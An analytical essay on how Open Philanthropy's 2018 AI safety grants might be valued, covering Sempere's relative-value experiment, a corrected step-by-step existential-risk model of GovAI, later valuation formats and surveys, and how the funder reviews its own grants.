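According to grant listings on the Longterm Wiki, Ought received another $5 million in May 2022 to build Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. Elicit fits Ought's original aim of using machine learning to help people think. But Open Philanthropy had supported Ought because it considered research on deliberation relevant to AI alignment, and a useful research assistant doesn't necessarily contribute to safety.

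According to Open Philanthropy, the grant paid for the two scholars' tuition, fees, living expenses and travel during their degrees. Its counterfactual value therefore depends largely on whether they could have studied without it. Sevilla commented that Cohen's work was hard to replace, but this would apply equally if another funder had been ready to pay. With only two recipients, one successful career could account for nearly all of the grant's value, so a high score in hindsight might reflect good selection or luck.

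The fellows were already promising when Open Philanthropy chose them. According to its 2018 profiles, six of the seven were PhD students and the seventh was about to become one. Chris Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind and a founding member of the project behind DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo. Noam Brown had worked on Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker. People with records like these would probably have had successful careers without the fellowship, so their later achievements are weak evidence of the money's effect.

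The fellowship could still have influenced what they worked on. Open Philanthropy wanted fellows to think about which research would be most valuable, and planned gatherings once or twice a year to build a community. It continued the programme with four more classes from 2019 to 2022, which it says cost about $7.5 million in total. Comparing the fellows' later research with that of applicants who narrowly missed out would give a much better idea of the grant's effect, although seven fellows is a very small sample.

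## What such estimates can tell a funder, and the alternatives

A funder can learn from relative values alone which grants did best, but not whether any of them justified the money. Sempere's main alternative was to estimate the good a grant does directly, in a unit such as basis points of existential risk. The estimator breaks the path from a grant to its effects into steps and puts a number on each. Sempere tried this on GovAI, which had clearly written out how it expected its work to help.

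### A step-by-step model of GovAI

The model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Sempere put the chance of someone building AGI before 2030 at 12%. If that happened, he gave a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, and if so, a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder. Finally, he assumed that GovAI had raised the chance of AGI going well in that case from 50% to 55%. The reduction in existential risk is the product of the three probabilities and the five-point gain:

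12% × 30% × 90% × 5 percentage points = 0.162%

This is 16.2 basis points (0.162%), exactly twice the 0.081% that Sempere reported. He probably also multiplied by the initial 50%, which is a mistake because the five percentage points are already the difference between the two chances.

Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges: 1% to 30% for AGI before 2030, 10% to 50% for Britain, 80% to 100% for DeepMind, and 0.1 to 10 percentage points for GovAI's effect. He reported a result of 0.52%, about six times his first estimate. But the means of his four distributions are about 9%, 25%, 89% and 2.6 points, which multiply to about 0.052%, a tenth of what he reported. Most of the drop from 0.162% comes from the GovAI range, whose mean is about half the original five points. He noted in the code that he had changed his mind about that number.

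To price the result, Sempere used an estimate by another writer, Linch, that a reduction of one basis point is worth $100 million to $1 billion. He applied this price to a reduction of 0.72%, which matches neither of his earlier results.

| Estimate | Basis points | Value at Linch's price |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers, as reported | 8.1 | $0.81 billion to $8.1 billion |
| Single numbers, recomputed | 16.2 | $1.6 billion to $16.2 billion |
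| Ranges, as reported | 52 | $5.2 billion to $52 billion |
| Figure used for the published valuation | 72 | $7.2 billion to $72 billion |
| Ranges, recomputed | 5.2 | $0.52 billion to $5.2 billion |

The published valuation is about 14 times the mean of 5.2 basis points that the ranges support. A long tail pulls that mean above the median, which is about 1.1 basis points. The 90% interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 20 basis points.

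Sempere concluded that GovAI looked like an outstanding opportunity if the estimate was correct. That conclusion still holds after the corrections, since even $520 million is over 40 times Open Philanthropy's whole 2018 package for the Future of Humanity Institute. But the model estimates the value of GovAI as an organisation, including any influence it gained through Dafoe's later job, and not how much of that value came from the 2018 grant. At $100 million per basis point, the GovAI grant would have been worth its cost if it had produced 1/1,200 of the 5.2 basis points. Almost any grant to GovAI would pass this test, so the test is little help in choosing between such grants.

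Eli Lifland thought the calculation too optimistic. He also trusted it less than most rough calculations because it left out field-building, which he considered GovAI's main route to impact, and he believed GovAI agreed. Sempere replied by pointing to Dafoe's position at DeepMind and said that a rough estimate was still meaningful. He had already allowed that the gain could be anywhere from under half a point to more than five. His reply defends the size of the effect he modelled but doesn't address the omission of field-building, which could make the total too low even if the five points are too high.

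The model also assigns GovAI no value if AGI arrives after 2030, or if anyone other than DeepMind in Britain builds it. Those cases make up almost 97% of the probability. Because the model uses lognormal ranges, it also can't represent the possibility that GovAI did harm.

### Quick comparisons and slower models

Sempere thought the pathway model much easier to scrutinise than the relative values, because its parts are explicit and people can challenge them one by one. He made slips in his own model, for example, but any reader can multiply the inputs and correct the result. Nobody can check Researcher 4's 71 points for GovAI in the same way. An explicit model is also easy to update. The funder, Coefficient Giving, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years. Someone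 who now put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 50% instead of 12% could multiply Sempere's result by about four.

Both methods favoured GovAI, but their agreement is weak confirmation because Sempere chose the key number in the model and wrote the briefing that the six researchers read.

Explicit models take longer, and few small grants come with an account of their expected effects as clear as GovAI's. Sempere hoped reusable templates would save time. He had once thought direct estimates of existential risk reduction might take too much work, but had become more convinced they were feasible, which was one reason he recommended them for important decisions. He thought relative values could still help expose disagreements. He also considered using them to align the intuitions of senior and junior grantmakers, but doubted this would happen, perhaps because the people able to do it had more valuable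 projects.

The experiment mainly tested relative values as a way to elicit people's judgments. Relative values can also be a format for reporting estimates made by any method. For example, a funder could build a pathway model for each grant and publish the results as ratios, with a conversion into basis points. Sempere thought the format might still be promising even if quick comparisons turned out to be a poor way to elicit values.

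One argument for the format, which Sempere credited to Ozzie Gooen, is that ratios may still hold after a change in what people care about or how they measure it. If the future turns out to be ten times larger than people thought, the value of every grant that protects it rises tenfold, and the ratios between those grants stay the same. But the ratios hold only when the change affects the grants' values by the same factor. If AGI arrives sooner than expected, a grant that influenced a leading company might gain value while a grant for training students loses it.

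QURI later developed the format into relative value functions, short programs that take any two items and return a distribution for the ratio of their values. In QURI's example, someone unsure how much good money does might value giving a person $1 at 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life, and giving them $5 at 0.005 to 500 minutes. If a reader treats those ranges as independent, the $1 appears to be worth more about 37% of the time, which is absurd. A program avoids this by defining $5 as just under five times as valuable as $1, so both values depend on the same uncertain quantity. Similarly, an evaluator could be fairly sure that one scholarship was worth twice as much as another without knowing how much either affected existential risk.

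A single ratio still fails when one of the items might be worth zero or less, as happened with some of the grants. QURI handles this by storing the two values as a linked pair of distributions. But a consistent program can hide inconsistencies in the judgment behind it, as the hierarchical tree does. One commenter thought the hard part was estimating the underlying values, and a better way of storing them doesn't make that easier.

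### One extra researcher as the unit

Another later attempt used a common unit from the start. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked blog readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods relative to one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme like MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), and kept 50 of the 61 responses. Respondents also valued $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker, which gave a median price of $125,000 per researcher. The author warned that the answers varied widely and that the results were only a very rough starting point.

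At such a price, MIRI's $150,000 retraining grant would have needed to produce 1.2 extra researchers to be worth its cost, and the $159,000 for Cohen and Krasheninnikov about 1.3. The $1,135,000 fellowship would have needed about nine, but it had only seven fellows, who were already in machine learning or about to start a PhD in it. To break even, it would have needed to make some of them much more valuable than a typical graduate of such a programme. That is possible, since the respondents valued a technical AI academic at about five typical researchers.

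Some of the other exchange rates in the survey drew strong objections. At the medians, a five-percentage-point improvement in US AI policy was worth about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 13 technical AI academics. One commenter found this extremely implausible given the US government's power over the leading AI companies. Another replied that the "5%" was so badly defined that any disagreement would turn into an argument over definitions. The $125,000 price avoids that problem because people can count researchers. But one commenter estimated that adding one person to a MATS cohort actually costs a fourth or a fifth of the survey's rounded price of $100,000. Others pointed out that the last person admitted may be weaker than the typical one, and that other organisations have often already paid to prepare them.

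### The cost of evaluating every grant

Sempere estimated that his experiment took 20 to 40 hours of work, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. This included his own time, the largest part of which was the 4 to 15 hours he spent on the write-up. He thought practice might reduce the total to about one hour per grant. He also expected the work to grow only in proportion to the number of grants, since evaluators could sort them into groups, compare them within each group, then compare the best from each.

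Sempere guessed that funders in effective altruism made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, based on a count of about 375 from three large funders. Evaluating them all would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff, fewer than he had expected. In practice, he would have to spread the work among many people, and coordinating them and interrupting their other work would take more time.

At $200 an hour, spending five hours estimating a grant's value would cost $1,000, or about 0.2% of the average grant in the experiment. Since the estimates were so unreliable, a funder could reasonably spend several times as much per grant to get better estimates.

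Lifland was more excited about thorough evaluations of whole organisations and research agendas than about extending shallow estimates to every grant. His approach would suit GovAI, which received several overlapping grants whose effects are hard to separate. A funder could study GovAI's work once instead of guessing at it again for each grant, though it would still have to judge what its own money added.

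One of the six researchers called the experiment's results "clearly mediocre" but a good basis for better work, and thought data was the main need. If a programme paid ten people, for example, the researcher thought evaluators should have a table of everything those people produced, with comments from others in the field. The researcher also suggested asking participants how valuable a council of judges would consider a grant, instead of how valuable they considered it themselves. The answers would be much more uncertain, but perhaps more useful to readers.

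### How the funder reviewed its own grants

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Open Philanthropy describes "hits-based" opportunities as unlikely to work but with a massive payoff if they do. A funder that gives this way should expect a few grants to produce most of the value, as Researcher 4 thought had happened here. Judging whether those few were valuable enough to justify the cost of all the grants requires an absolute estimate. At Linch's lower price, the nine grants together needed to reduce existential risk by about 0.04 basis points to be worth their cost. The GovAI grant could have done this alone if it had produced 1% of the effect in the recomputed model.

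But that would not justify the other eight grants. They were reasonable bets only if Open Philanthropy could not have predicted which grants would succeed, so the relevant evidence is what its staff believed in 2018.

Little of that evidence is public. For the GovAI grant, Open Philanthropy published a few sentences giving the amount, the purpose, the lead researcher and its own earlier support. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025), on a $5.4 million AI governance grant, is similarly brief.

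The funder's more detailed internal write-ups typically included the case for a grant, reservations about it, and an optional section for predictions, according to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022). By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the funder's causes. Of the 1,345 that had come due, staff had marked 743 as true or false.

Those 743 forecasts were modestly accurate. Prieto measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The staff scored 0.217. Their probabilities mostly matched how often things happened, but the staff were not very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Prieto noted that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and that more accuracy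 would take much more time.

People usually scored their own predictions, which Prieto listed as a source of bias. Most of the predictions were about something other than a grant's value. His seven examples include whether a grantee would hire staff on time and whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. None is about what would have happened without the money, although Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, listed this among the "uncertain, subjective judgments" behind the funder's decisions.

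In its review of 2018, Open Philanthropy saw "hints of impact" in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where its giving was most mature and near-term, but it made no such claim for AI. It planned to develop its impact evaluation as a major priority the following year, to put its work under more scrutiny.

A critic who had built up an AI policy group called CAIP later argued that such scrutiny is especially hard in AI governance, because a funder trying to prevent an AI catastrophe gets no feedback comparable to a malaria funder's case counts. The critic wanted funders to score applications against written criteria, as many traditional foundations do, and complained of never learning what results Open Philanthropy expected for $2 million. Grantees have an interest in clearer rules, but the proposal would also help evaluators, who could compare results with standards set in advance.

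A fair account of a portfolio would also subtract any harm its grants did. Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for funding AI work, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. For example, publicity about the risks could lead to inaccurate media coverage and then to premature regulation. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million, partly in return for a board seat. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, has acknowledged that some people think OpenAI made the world worse by speeding up AI and adding to the hype.

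Dividing 100 points among grants works badly when one of them does harm. If three grants are worth 60, 40 and −50 units, scaling them to add up to 100 turns them into 120, 80 and −100. The two good grants now look twice as valuable because the third did harm.

More recently, the funder has described its record mainly through its successes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists its "biggest wins", including its early support for AI safety. One example is MATS, whose forerunner received $250,000 in 2019 and had five fellows in its first cohort. MATS now takes around 100 people per cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some would have done so anyway, and a list of wins leaves out early grants that failed. Sempere's exercise had the advantage of including every large grant labelled as AI in 2018, whether or not it succeeded.

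The sums are now far larger. Coefficient Giving says its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. To speed up decisions, it now requires only one person besides the main investigator to actively sign off on a typical grant. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. In describing these changes, it does not mention any new review of how past grants turned out.

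A quick review of a year's grants would not take much time. Coefficient Giving says its technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million in total. At Sempere's 2.6 to 4.9 hours each, valuing 200 grants would take about 520 to 980 hours, or a quarter to half of one person's working year. But Coefficient Giving also says staff time is the main limit on its impact, so the review would probably leave less time for making new grants.
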